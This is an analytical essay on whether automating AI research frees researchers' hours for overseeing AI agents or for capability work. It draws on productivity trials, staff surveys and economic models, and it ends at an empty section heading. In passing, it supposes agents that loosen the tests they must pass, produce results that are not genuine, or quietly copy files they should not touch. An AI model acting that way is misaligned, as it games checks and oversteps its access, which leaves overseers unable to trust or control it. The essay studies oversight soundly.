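# How automating research work changes the way AI researchers divide their time between oversight and capability development

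## What counts as oversight, and the argument that automation frees time for it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, such as finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and reading other people's research. Most of these systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers hand over more of their tasks with each new generation of models.

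Researchers who no longer type most of their code have time for other work. They could spend it on capability development, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. They could spend it on safety research, which is meant to make the systems behave as intended and to prevent harm from them. Or they could spend it on oversight, which means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking what an agent has produced. One hopeful argument about automation is that researchers will spend a good share of this time on oversight.

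### The work, and the parts that AI tools take over

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, divides a researcher's work into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The phases are decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. O\*NET is a US database of occupations, and its entry for computer researchers is too coarse to show which parts of the job AI now does. The paper's three authors, who call their scheme a first attempt, rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has since used the scale, and in August 2026 it put 26% of its AI R&D at level 4, where AI does most of the task and a person supervises.

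Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would write better programs if its training data held fewer duplicates. She first decides whether the idea deserves computing time ahead of other ideas. She then designs an experiment that trains one small model on the original data and another on the data with fewer duplicates, and chooses a test to compare them. She writes the training script and the filter that removes duplicates, runs both training jobs, and watches for crashes. Finally, she analyzes whether the difference in scores is real and reports the result to whoever might use the filter in a full-scale run.

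Coding tools mainly affect the build phase, where they write and debug code. Experiment tools belong to the run phase, which in Epoch's scheme also includes maintaining the hardware and keeping the finished model available to users. They also help with analysis by drawing charts and finding patterns across runs. Literature tools, which find and summarise papers, have no phase of their own. An earlier scheme in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) listed "studying other work" separately, but under the newer headings reading fits best as part of deciding and designing.

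The phases are not a very good guide to which tasks can be automated. Within the run phase, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. The eight researchers and engineers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 had similarly thought that monitoring was among the easier tasks to automate, and were unsure about organising large training jobs.

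The participants in those interviews spent relatively little dedicated time on planning and hypotheses, though the success of their projects depended on both, and a great deal on coding and debugging. The tools are therefore strongest in the phases that take the most hours, which makes it plausible that automation would free time. The remaining work takes people less time but requires more judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its model Claude as matching skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, with large gaps remaining when it has to choose the goal.

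### Oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with Epoch's scheme, offers a usable set of definitions. Under these, an actor has oversight over the R&D process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. Understanding is a state and control is an act, and an actor performs oversight only through the act. Because the control must be informed, an engineer who approves an agent's change without understanding what the change does has exercised control of a sort, but hardly oversight.

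Three quantities follow. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, and takes in people, their expertise and their tools, such as monitoring software. The oversight gap is

gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved,

where "achieved" means what people and their tools actually carry out. Capacity does not appear in the subtraction. It sets a ceiling on what a laboratory can achieve, and Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory may stay well below the ceiling because of cost or plain negligence.

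Suppose agents at a small laboratory produce 100 code changes a week that someone should check. The staff could check 80 but check only 50, leaving a gap of 50. Automation then frees enough hours for them to check 120. Their capacity has risen by half, but the gap remains 50 until they check more changes.

Real oversight can't simply be counted in code changes, because one change may alter a colour in a chart and another the reward that shapes a model's behaviour. Oversight also costs money and slows research, and people weigh these drawbacks against safety differently, so there is no neutral answer to how much a laboratory needs. Chan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking only whether demand for oversight goes up or down. That is enough to judge the effect of automation, but not whether a given laboratory has enough oversight.

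Their claim about time is one sentence in a longer list. They write that AI R&D automation could allow human researchers to spend more time on oversight by automating routine tasks such as writing code or running experiments. A footnote adds that in practice researchers could spend the time advancing capabilities, which could increase the demand for oversight by speeding up AI progress. This caveat weakens the argument more than its place in a footnote suggests. The freed time narrows the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved if researchers spend it on oversight, but it adds no oversight and may widen the gap if they spend it on capabilities.

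Automation might also help oversight in ways other than freeing time. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's. Software can also be monitored continuously, which few employees would tolerate. AI tools might do some of the overseeing, and more capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people do. But Toner and colleagues expected human oversight to decline as AI took on more of the research, because researchers already struggled to understand the outputs of 2025 systems and competition leaves less time for review. Their forecast came from a workshop and rests on the participants' judgement rather than a count of hours.

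### Oversight and safety research

Oversight is distinct from safety research. Safety research is one kind of project, while oversight is something people do to any project, including safety projects. If an agent runs the experiments for a study of deception in language models, somebody needs to check that agent's work too. Laboratories report the two separately, when they report them at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents as one measurement and the allocation of computing power as another. OpenAI reports that documented workweeks in Safety and Alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This figure counts safety research and does not measure how much agent-written code people reviewed.

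Some activities sit awkwardly across this line.

An engineer who checks an agent's training code for bugs is doing oversight on the plainest reading of Chan and colleagues' definition, which gives reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors as an example. This is not safety research, since nobody learns anything about how to make AI systems behave. It can also serve capability development. If the bug was wasting a third of the computing power in a training run, fixing it gives the laboratory a stronger model for the same money. The engineer might also notice that the agent had loosened the test it had to pass, so what the review controls depends on what the engineer is looking for.

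Writing an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, is harder to classify. Toner and colleagues list the design of benchmarks and other capability evaluations among the tasks of AI R&D, which they define as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This is reasonable, because a laboratory that can measure a skill can train for it. But an evaluation of whether a model will sabotage the experiments it works on is safety research. Either kind of evaluation becomes oversight only when someone runs it on a model that is about to join the research work and, because of the score, keeps the model out or gives it fewer permissions.

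A secure test environment, or sandbox, is a sealed-off set of machines in which an agent can work without reaching real systems. Toner and colleagues count building simulation environments as ordinary engineering work in capability R&D, and they mention an employee of a leading company who had used AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models. A sandbox and a training environment can share much of their engineering. A laboratory that builds a sandbox to contain its agents adds to its oversight capacity, but oversight occurs only once agents run inside it and either the containment stops them or someone examines what they tried to do. A good sandbox also helps capability work, because it lets the laboratory run more agents with fewer interruptions.

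These cases are easier to classify if one asks what the hour does (carry out research, control it, or build the means of controlling it) separately from which kind of project it helps. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, need a single label for each activity because they want a definition that could limit the computing power companies use for capabilities. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, since a company under such a limit has a strong incentive to relabel its work. That rule is sensible for limiting computing power but too blunt for sorting researchers' hours, because the bug review above is both oversight and capability work, and a single label would leave out one or the other.

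Under this definition, oversight secures the outputs the actor desires, and a laboratory may desire a faster training run. Review hours can therefore rise steeply while serving only capability development. For example, engineers who each spent 25 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it might now spend 10 hours directing agents that write the code and 20 reviewing the agents' work. If they check only whether each change will speed up the training run, their time sheets would show four times as much oversight as before, even though nobody had checked what the agents did with their access to the cluster or whether favorable test results were genuine.

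At Anthropic, human code review has already become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that once one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall speed. A company in that position has a commercial reason to add review hours, whatever it thinks about safety. The review still has some safety value, because people who read the code every week maintain an understanding of the system that they will need for any other kind of oversight. But an observer cannot tell from a rise in review hours alone whether the company is doing more review for commercial reasons or for safety.

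### The argument in four premises

Chan and colleagues claim only that automation could allow more time for oversight, and that is hard to dispute. The stronger conclusion, that the freed time will narrow the oversight gap, needs four premises:

1. Automation frees hours on net.
2. Those hours stay with people who could oversee, and these people spend them on oversight.
3. An hour of oversight buys as much control as before.
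4. Oversight demand does not grow faster than the hours supplied.

The words "on net" distinguish time freed from time saved. Time saved is the reduction in the hours a fixed task takes once a researcher uses AI. Time freed is what remains for other work after the researcher has directed the AI, waited for it and corrected it. If an agent saves an engineer 16 hours of programming but she spends 9 hours instructing it, waiting for it and checking its work, it has freed 7 hours. If 4 of the 9 hours were careful review, she can count them as time spent using the agent, which leaves 7 hours freed, or as oversight, in which case the agent freed 11 hours and she has already used 4. Either way she has 7 hours left, so she can't count the 4 hours as oversight and still have 11 for other work.

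The second premise can fail for reasons that have little to do with anyone's intentions about safety. A company may respond to automation by employing fewer researchers, so the freed hours are no longer available. It may keep everyone and start more capability projects, a possibility raised in the footnote. Or the people with freed hours may not know the system well enough to judge it, since capacity includes expertise as well as time.

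There are arguments for and against the third premise. Chan and colleagues suggest that automated research could produce results that people find hard to follow, and that researchers who stop working with the code by hand could lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice errors. But better logs and AI-assisted review could make each hour of oversight more effective. If the losses outweigh the gains, a team can spend more hours on oversight and still have less control. For example, a team that goes from 10 hours of oversight a week to 12, but gets a fifth less control from each hour, ends up with the equivalent of 9.6 of its old hours.

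Premise 4 covers the volume of work that agents produce, the rate at which they make mistakes and the stakes of each decision. "Faster" has to refer to amounts here, not percentages, because a laboratory that starts out behind falls further behind if its oversight and its need for oversight grow by the same percentage. For example, a laboratory that needs 15 hours of oversight a week and carries out 10 has a gap of 5 hours. If both figures grow by 20%, it needs 18 hours and carries out 12, and the gap grows to 6.

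If all four premises hold, freed time will not leave the gap wider, and the gap will narrow if demand grows by less than the hours supplied. None of the premises is strictly necessary. A very large number of freed hours could make up for a drop in the control each hour provides, and the gap could shrink without any freed time if AI systems made fewer errors or oversaw each other well. So if a premise fails, this argument for better oversight fails, but oversight could still improve in other ways.

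Premises 2 and 4 are not independent, though, and a little algebra brings out how much hangs on the footnote. Let *s* be the share of freed hours that goes to oversight, and let the rest go to capability development. Suppose each of those capability hours creates a need for *k* further hours of oversight, and hold everything else fixed. For every freed hour, the oversight achieved rises by *s* and demand rises by *k*(1 − *s*). The gap narrows only if *s* is greater than *k*(1 − *s*), that is, if

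*s* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If *k* is one quarter, the laboratory breaks even by giving a fifth of the freed time to oversight. To come out ahead, it has to give more than half if *k* is 1, and more than three quarters if *k* is 3. The value of *k* is currently unknown. Chan and colleagues say that data on the consequences of automation, as opposed to its extent, are scarce.

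## How many hours automation frees

Premise 1, that automation frees hours on net, is open to doubt, even though it looks like the safest of the four. Directing and correcting agents takes up part of the time saved, and a researcher may spend the rest on scripts she would never have bothered to write by hand. Those scripts may be worth having, but they use up hours that could have gone to oversight.

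### An illustrative week

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. AI makes her coding four times faster and doubles her speed at running experiments and reading literature. It doesn't reduce the time she spends on judgement and review, and she now also spends time directing and correcting agents.

| Activity | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 | 4× | 4 |
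| Running experiments | 8 | 2× | 4 |
| Reading literature | 4 | 2× | 2 |
| Judgement and review | 12 | none | 12 |
| Directing and correcting agents | 0 | | 6 |
| Total | 40 | | 28 |

AI saves the researcher 18 hours on coding, experiments and reading, but she spends 6 hours directing and correcting the agents, so 12 hours are freed. Work that used to take her 40 hours now takes 28, which makes her about 1.4 times faster overall. Her coding is four times faster, but it filled only 16 of the 40 hours. Even if the agents wrote all her code instantly, the same work would still take 24 hours.

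More generally, if an activity used to take *h* hours and now goes *g* times faster, and directing and correcting takes *d* hours, then

hours freed = sum of *h* − sum of (*h* / *g*) − *d*.

The number of hours freed depends more on *d*, the time she spends directing and correcting agents, than one would expect from the headline speed-ups. Making her coding eight times faster instead of four would free only 2 more hours, and 2 more hours of correcting agents would cancel that gain. If *d* were 18 hours, she would have no time left over. *d* is likely to grow as agents produce more work, especially if people review it more slowly.

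Now suppose she spends her 12 freed hours on more code. If 4 of the 6 hours of directing and correcting go to coding, then code that used to take her 16 hours now takes 8, and in the extra 12 hours she can produce code that would once have taken 24. She produces 2.5 times as much code and has none of the freed hours left.

How much AI speeds up a researcher depends on which tasks one counts. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks (the work a person would do without AI), the speed-up on new tasks (the work she chooses once she has AI) and the gain in value. For example, if a researcher's old tasks take 28 hours with AI instead of 40, the speed-up on them is about 1.4. If her new tasks take 40 hours with AI and would have taken 64 by hand, the speed-up on those is 1.6. METR shows that, under some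 simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two speed-ups.

The gap can be much wider than this. METR describes an engineer who divides her time between documents, which always take an hour, and code changes, which used to take five hours and now take one. Her speed-up is 67% on the tasks she did before the change and 200% on the tasks she does now, while the value of her work rises by 124%. This ordering assumes that people spend their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them. METR warns that people act on the speed-up they perceive, which may differ from the real one, and that this could reverse the order.

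Only the speed-up on old tasks measures how many hours AI has freed. If that speed-up is *u*, AI frees 40 × (1 − 1/*u*) hours in a 40-hour week. Using the new-task speed-up of 1.6 in this formula would give 15 free hours instead of 12.

### Trials that timed the work

In the most careful direct test of premise 1, AI tools slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The codebases averaged 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

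The developers listed their tasks before the draw, so they could not make AI look better by adding easy jobs afterwards. This brings the trial close to measuring the speed-up on old tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

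The team labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds in 84 hours of usable screen recordings from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

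Much of this effort went into code that nobody used. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they had often read, tested or modified the others before rejecting them. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. Some of that reading was oversight by the definitions used earlier, but developers did it to get the task done, and it took up time in a working day that had become longer.

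These results date from the first half of 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. The setting was also hard for AI because the developers knew their code so well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, and several found AI most useful for unfamiliar work. A researcher writing a short script for a new experiment may benefit far more than someone maintaining a ten-year-old library. Still, the developers misjudged their own speed, which is worrying for any laboratory that relies on staff estimates.

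METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update the result with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. By the central estimates, a returning developer would save about 3 of the 16 hours of coding in the example, and a new recruit would save a little over half an hour.

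METR does not trust these estimates and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest savings and makes the trial less useful for judging agents, since people increasingly give agents long tasks like these.

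Another difficulty is that developers often work on something unrelated while an agent runs, and some told METR that they could no longer say how long a task had taken. A researcher running several agents may lose few hours to waiting, but her free time comes in short stretches between interruptions. These may be long enough to approve a routine command, but probably not to understand a change to how a model is trained.

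The evidence is thinner for the other activities in the example week. The METR recordings show developers spending a smaller share of their time on searching and reading, but that includes looking up any information needed for a coding task, and the total time per task went up. Neither METR's trials nor Anthropic's staff surveys measured how long researchers take to find, screen and read papers. The assumed doubling of reading speed is therefore a guess, but removing it only lowers the researcher's free time from 12 hours to 10. The assumed doubling of experiment speed affects the total more, and it is more plausible for monitoring runs than for launching them, given the success rates OpenAI reports for its agents.

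### Staff estimates and merged code

Surveys suggest much larger gains than the trials do. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times faster. When METR asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers fell between 1.4 and 2 times.

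The difference matters a great deal for premise 1. A threefold speed-up on all of someone's old work would free almost 27 hours of a 40-hour week. Gains in value of 1.4 and 2 times correspond to about 11 and 20 hours. If METR's ordering holds, the speed-up on old tasks is no larger than the gain in value, so these figures are upper limits. The 12 hours in the example are therefore possible, provided the respondents estimated their own gains correctly.

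There are reasons to doubt the gains reported in METR's survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

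Anthropic got a still higher estimate when it polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much output with its model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work that inflates such estimates. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that 40 hours of old work now takes 10. But the researcher in the example spends 12 hours on judgement and review alone, so she could not reach that gain on her old work unless AI shortened those hours as well.

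Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant. It still finds the overall claim plausible, partly because of how much code its engineers now produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic compares the figure with 2021–2025, which includes the first year of growth. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

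METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what such an increase means for research. Kwa (2026) presents the calculation as his own opinion, and notes that others at METR disagree with it. He assumes that before AI a researcher spent a share β of her time on code, and that research needs both code and other work. In the simplest version of his model, if code output rises by a factor *M* while other work stays the same, research output rises by

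*U* = *M*^β.

If researchers spend half their time on code, an eightfold increase in code produces about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8). The gain is smaller because each additional piece of code adds less when thinking and planning have not also grown.

Kwa then lowers the figure to between 2.3 and 2.7, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters most. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor of 1.83, the trial's central estimate, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa considers roughly 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone, and adds that help with other parts of research would raise it.

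A researcher whose output rises 2.8-fold may have no more free time than before. In the simple version of Kwa's model, she still spends half her week on code and uses the faster tools to write more of it. If she wrote only as much code as before, the eightfold increase in coding speed would cut her 20 hours of coding to 2.5 and free 17.5 hours, almost half her week. The speed-up would be 1.8 on her old tasks and 4.5 on her new ones. The time that automation frees therefore depends on the work she chooses to do.

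The amount of merged code also doesn't show whether people spend fewer hours coding. Kwa calculates that an eightfold increase in merged code is consistent with researchers now spending 17% of their time on code, if extra code is a poor substitute for other research work and AI has made coding 23 times faster, or 83%, if extra code is a good substitute and coding is about 5 times faster. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time, as Kwa suggests.

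Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI R&D. The survey did not ask about hours. Its key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the survey because the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

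The reviewers also thought the framing might push people towards low answers. Anthropic stated in the questionnaire that it would use the answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up with the five employees whose initial answers implied a greater risk. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the survey.

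These flaws would make AI look less capable, whereas the productivity surveys probably make it look more useful than it is, so correcting every staff survey in the same direction would be wrong. For future productivity surveys, METR recommends defining the gain in terms of value and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it more soberly than the people using the tools. For premise 1, a laboratory would also need to ask how long last year's work would take today and how many hours people spend directing and correcting agents.

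### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

AI tools in 2026 probably free hours for researchers who keep doing the same work, though nobody has measured how many. However, few researchers keep their work the same. In August 2025, well before the poll about Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive on average. For almost every type of task, they reported a small reduction in time spent and a larger increase in output.

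We would expect this if people use most of the time they save to do more of the same work. An engineer who used to fix four bugs in four hours might now fix seven in three and a half, which gets 75% more done and frees half an hour. Some employees spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they hadn't written.

Employees also estimated in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* that no one would have done 27% of the work they did with Claude if Claude hadn't. The figure is approximate because respondents chose from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. They were also not anonymous and may have wanted to present Claude favourably, so the real share could be quite different. If we treat both percentages as shares of working hours, 27% of 59% is 16% of the week, or about 6 hours out of 40. That would take up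 half of the 12 hours freed in the example.

The extra work included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, exploratory experiments and small fixes to annoying tools. Some of this work saves time later, and better tests can also help people oversee what agents produce. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used Anthropic's coding agent to build new features more than half the time, and much of that work was running extra experiments. The team's freed time seems to have gone largely into capability development.

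A later case shows that estimated savings can overstate the time freed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software interface by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable, but they took some of the engineer's time and did not free four years of anyone's, because no one would otherwise have spent four years on them. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for AI-assisted work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the apparent speed-up implies.

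Such projects take up time even when agents do nearly all the work. If the researcher in the example uses her 12 free hours to start three of them, and each needs an hour of instructions and two hours of checking and correction, she has 3 hours left. She may also have to maintain the projects if people start to rely on the results. She is unlikely to run out of things to try, since Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, tools and initiatives among its staff, far more than the company can pursue.

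In its 2025 study, Anthropic could not tell how its employees had spent the time they saved. It suggested that the time may have gone to more engineering, other kinds of work, using Claude or reviewing its output, or activities outside work. Only reviewing Claude's output is clearly oversight, and the example week already includes that time in the 6 hours spent directing and correcting agents.

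## Economic models of how hours move when one task becomes cheaper

Premise 2 requires researchers to spend their freed hours on oversight. Suppose for now that they divide their week to get the most useful output, with no special concern for safety and no preference for either kind of work. Economic theory is fairly clear about how they would divide their time. The answer depends mainly on how well capability work can substitute for oversight, which nobody seems to have estimated.

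### A model with two tasks

A researcher divides her week into *h_c* hours of capability work and *h_o* hours of oversight. She completes *A_c* units of work per hour of capability work and *A_o* units per hour of oversight. Capability work counts towards useful output with weight *a*, between 0 and 1, and oversight counts with weight 1 − *a*. A laboratory's commercial incentives help determine *a*, but the model takes it as given.

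Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ here. The elasticity is a number saying how easily one input replaces the other. Useful output *Y* is

*Y* = [*a*(*A_c* *h_c*)^ρ + (1 − *a*)(*A_o* *h_o*)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If one more hour of oversight would add more to *Y* than one more hour of capability work, the researcher gains by moving an hour across. She keeps moving hours until the last hour of each adds the same amount. Differentiating *Y* with respect to each kind of hour, and dropping the factor that both results share, gives

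*a* × *A_c*^ρ × *h_c*^(ρ − 1) = (1 − *a*) × *A_o*^ρ × *h_o*^(ρ − 1).

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, this rearranges to

*h_o* / *h_c* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*)^σ × (*A_o*/*A_c*)^(σ − 1).

Suppose she starts with 32 hours of capability work and 8 of oversight. AI then makes her four times as productive at capability work but doesn't change her productivity at oversight. *A_o*/*A_c* falls to a quarter of its old value, so the ratio of oversight to capability hours changes from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4^(1 − σ).

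| σ | Oversight's share of hours | Oversight hours | Capability hours | Capability work done, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13.3 | 26.7 | 3.3× |
| 1 | 20% | 8 | 32 | 4× |
| 2 | 6% | 2.4 | 37.6 | 4.7× |

The same improvement in AI can therefore raise her oversight hours by two thirds or remove most of them. (The weight *a* differs between the rows, because each one needs a different weight to produce an 80/20 split at the start. It is 0.94 when σ is 0.5, 0.8 when σ is 1 and 0.67 when σ is 2.)

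Her old amount of capability work now takes 8 hours, so AI has freed 24. When σ is 0.5, she spends 5.3 of those hours on oversight and 18.7 on further capability work. When σ is 1, all 24 go to capability work, as in the simplest version of Kwa's model. When σ is 2, she spends all 24 on capability work and moves another 5.6 hours to it from oversight.

Even in the favourable case, σ = 0.5, the oversight gap may not narrow. Oversight gets 22% of the freed hours, so by the break-even condition derived earlier, the gap narrows only if each additional hour of capability work creates a need for less than about 17 minutes of oversight. Because each hour produces four times as much as before, it could easily create a need for more than that.

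### What makes the tasks complements or substitutes

Oversight and capability work are complements, with σ below 1, when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Suppose a laboratory requires an engineer to understand every change before it enters the training code. If agents start writing four times as many changes, a queue forms, and the engineer accomplishes more by reviewing changes than by writing new ones. Automating capability work therefore moves her hours towards review.

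Oversight and capability work are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution σ above 1, when extra capability work can make up for missing oversight. For example, a team that wants a reliable filter for training data could read one filter's code closely, or it could have agents write five filters, train a small model on the output of each, and keep the filter whose model scores best. As agents get cheaper, the second method becomes more attractive and the team reads less code.

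When the elasticity of substitution σ equals 1, the two tasks still help each other, so speeding up capability work makes each hour of oversight more valuable. But the value of an hour of capability work rises by the same factor, so the researcher has no reason to change how she divides her time. She moves hours towards oversight only if the shortage of oversight becomes severe enough to outweigh the greater productivity of capability work. People sometimes argue that AI will push researchers towards oversight because oversight makes the rest of their work more valuable, but that argument needs this stronger condition.

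Different kinds of oversight probably have different elasticities. Reviewing an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase looks like a strong complement, at least while the laboratory requires someone to review each change. But a laboratory can drop that requirement or accept quicker reviews, so the elasticity may be higher over a year than over a week.

Checks on what agents do with their access to a cluster may add very little to useful output as the laboratory counts it, in which case they have a small weight in the model and start with few hours. Suppose such checks take 2% of the week and σ is 0.5. Because the tasks are complements, a fourfold gain in the productivity of all other work doubles the ratio of checking hours to other hours, but this raises the checks' share of the week to only about 4%.

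AI can speed up oversight as well. If oversight becomes twice as productive while capability work becomes four times as productive, oversight's share of hours rises from 20% to 26% when σ is 0.5, compared with 33% if only capability work speeds up. When σ is 2, the share falls to 11%, compared with 6%. Better oversight tools therefore leave fewer hours for oversight when σ is 0.5 and more when σ is 2, but people get more oversight done with the tools in both cases.

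Some economic models of AI research assume that research tasks are complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, and allocates labour and computing power to maximise research output, as a profit-maximising developer would. The low elasticity is an assumption about research tasks in general, so it would support the hopeful rows of the table only if a developer needed oversight in the same way that it needs experiments or code.

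### When a machine takes over a whole task

In the two-task model, AI makes an hour of capability work more productive, but a person still has to supply the hour. The result changes when a machine takes over a task completely. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses this case for jobs in which the qualities of many tasks multiply together, so that one weak part ruins the whole. The economist Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" for this kind of production in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. If a machine takes one over, at whatever quality it can reach, she has more time for each remaining task and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

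Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours a week on each of four essential tasks: coding, designing experiments, analysing results and checking that the results are genuine. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours she gives it, and the value of her research is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over the coding and does it as well as she did, she can divide the freed hours equally among the other three tasks. Each of them, including checking, gains 3.3 hours and becomes a third better, so the value of her research rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. The laboratory would benefit as long as the machine's code were more than 42% as good as hers.

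Gans and Goldfarb also found that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the example, a second machine would have to reach 59% of her original quality at analysis to be worth using, because she now spends more time on analysis and does it better. Firms may also find a package of tools worth adopting when no single tool would be, so adoption can jump even if the machines improve gradually. On this account, estimates that add up the exposure of separate tasks will overstate how much labour AI displaces.

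This is the best theoretical support for the second premise, but it depends on two conditions that AI research may not meet. One is that the machine must take over the task entirely. When qualities multiply and AI only makes coding faster, the model behaves like the σ = 1 row of the table, and the researcher spends as many hours coding as before. On Epoch AI's scale, only level 5 comes close to a full handover, because supervision at level 4 still takes up part of the researcher's week.

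Oversight gets a share of the freed time only if it is also one of the tasks whose quality multiplies to determine output. Checking for false results meets this condition when a false result would ruin the project. But an experiment may work just as well if an agent has quietly copied files it should not have touched, so a researcher who maximises output has no reason to check for that.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives a simpler account that covers jobs in general. He discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy, and the cheaper, better service might attract more clients. But there might also be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans thinks the outcome depends on demand, the expertise the remaining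 tasks require, and whether firms redesign the job.

How employers redraw jobs matters a great deal for oversight. Gans describes a radiologist whose hospital buys software that reads images. The hospital could give her a broad role, talking to physicians and monitoring the software, or it could have her only talk to physicians and hire a specialist to monitor the software. He expects software firms in particular to separate oversight from technical execution fairly quickly. A laboratory that did so could hire reviewers to increase oversight without changing how its researchers divide their hours. It could also tell its researchers that checking is now someone else's job and then hire too few reviewers.

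### The attention of the person in charge

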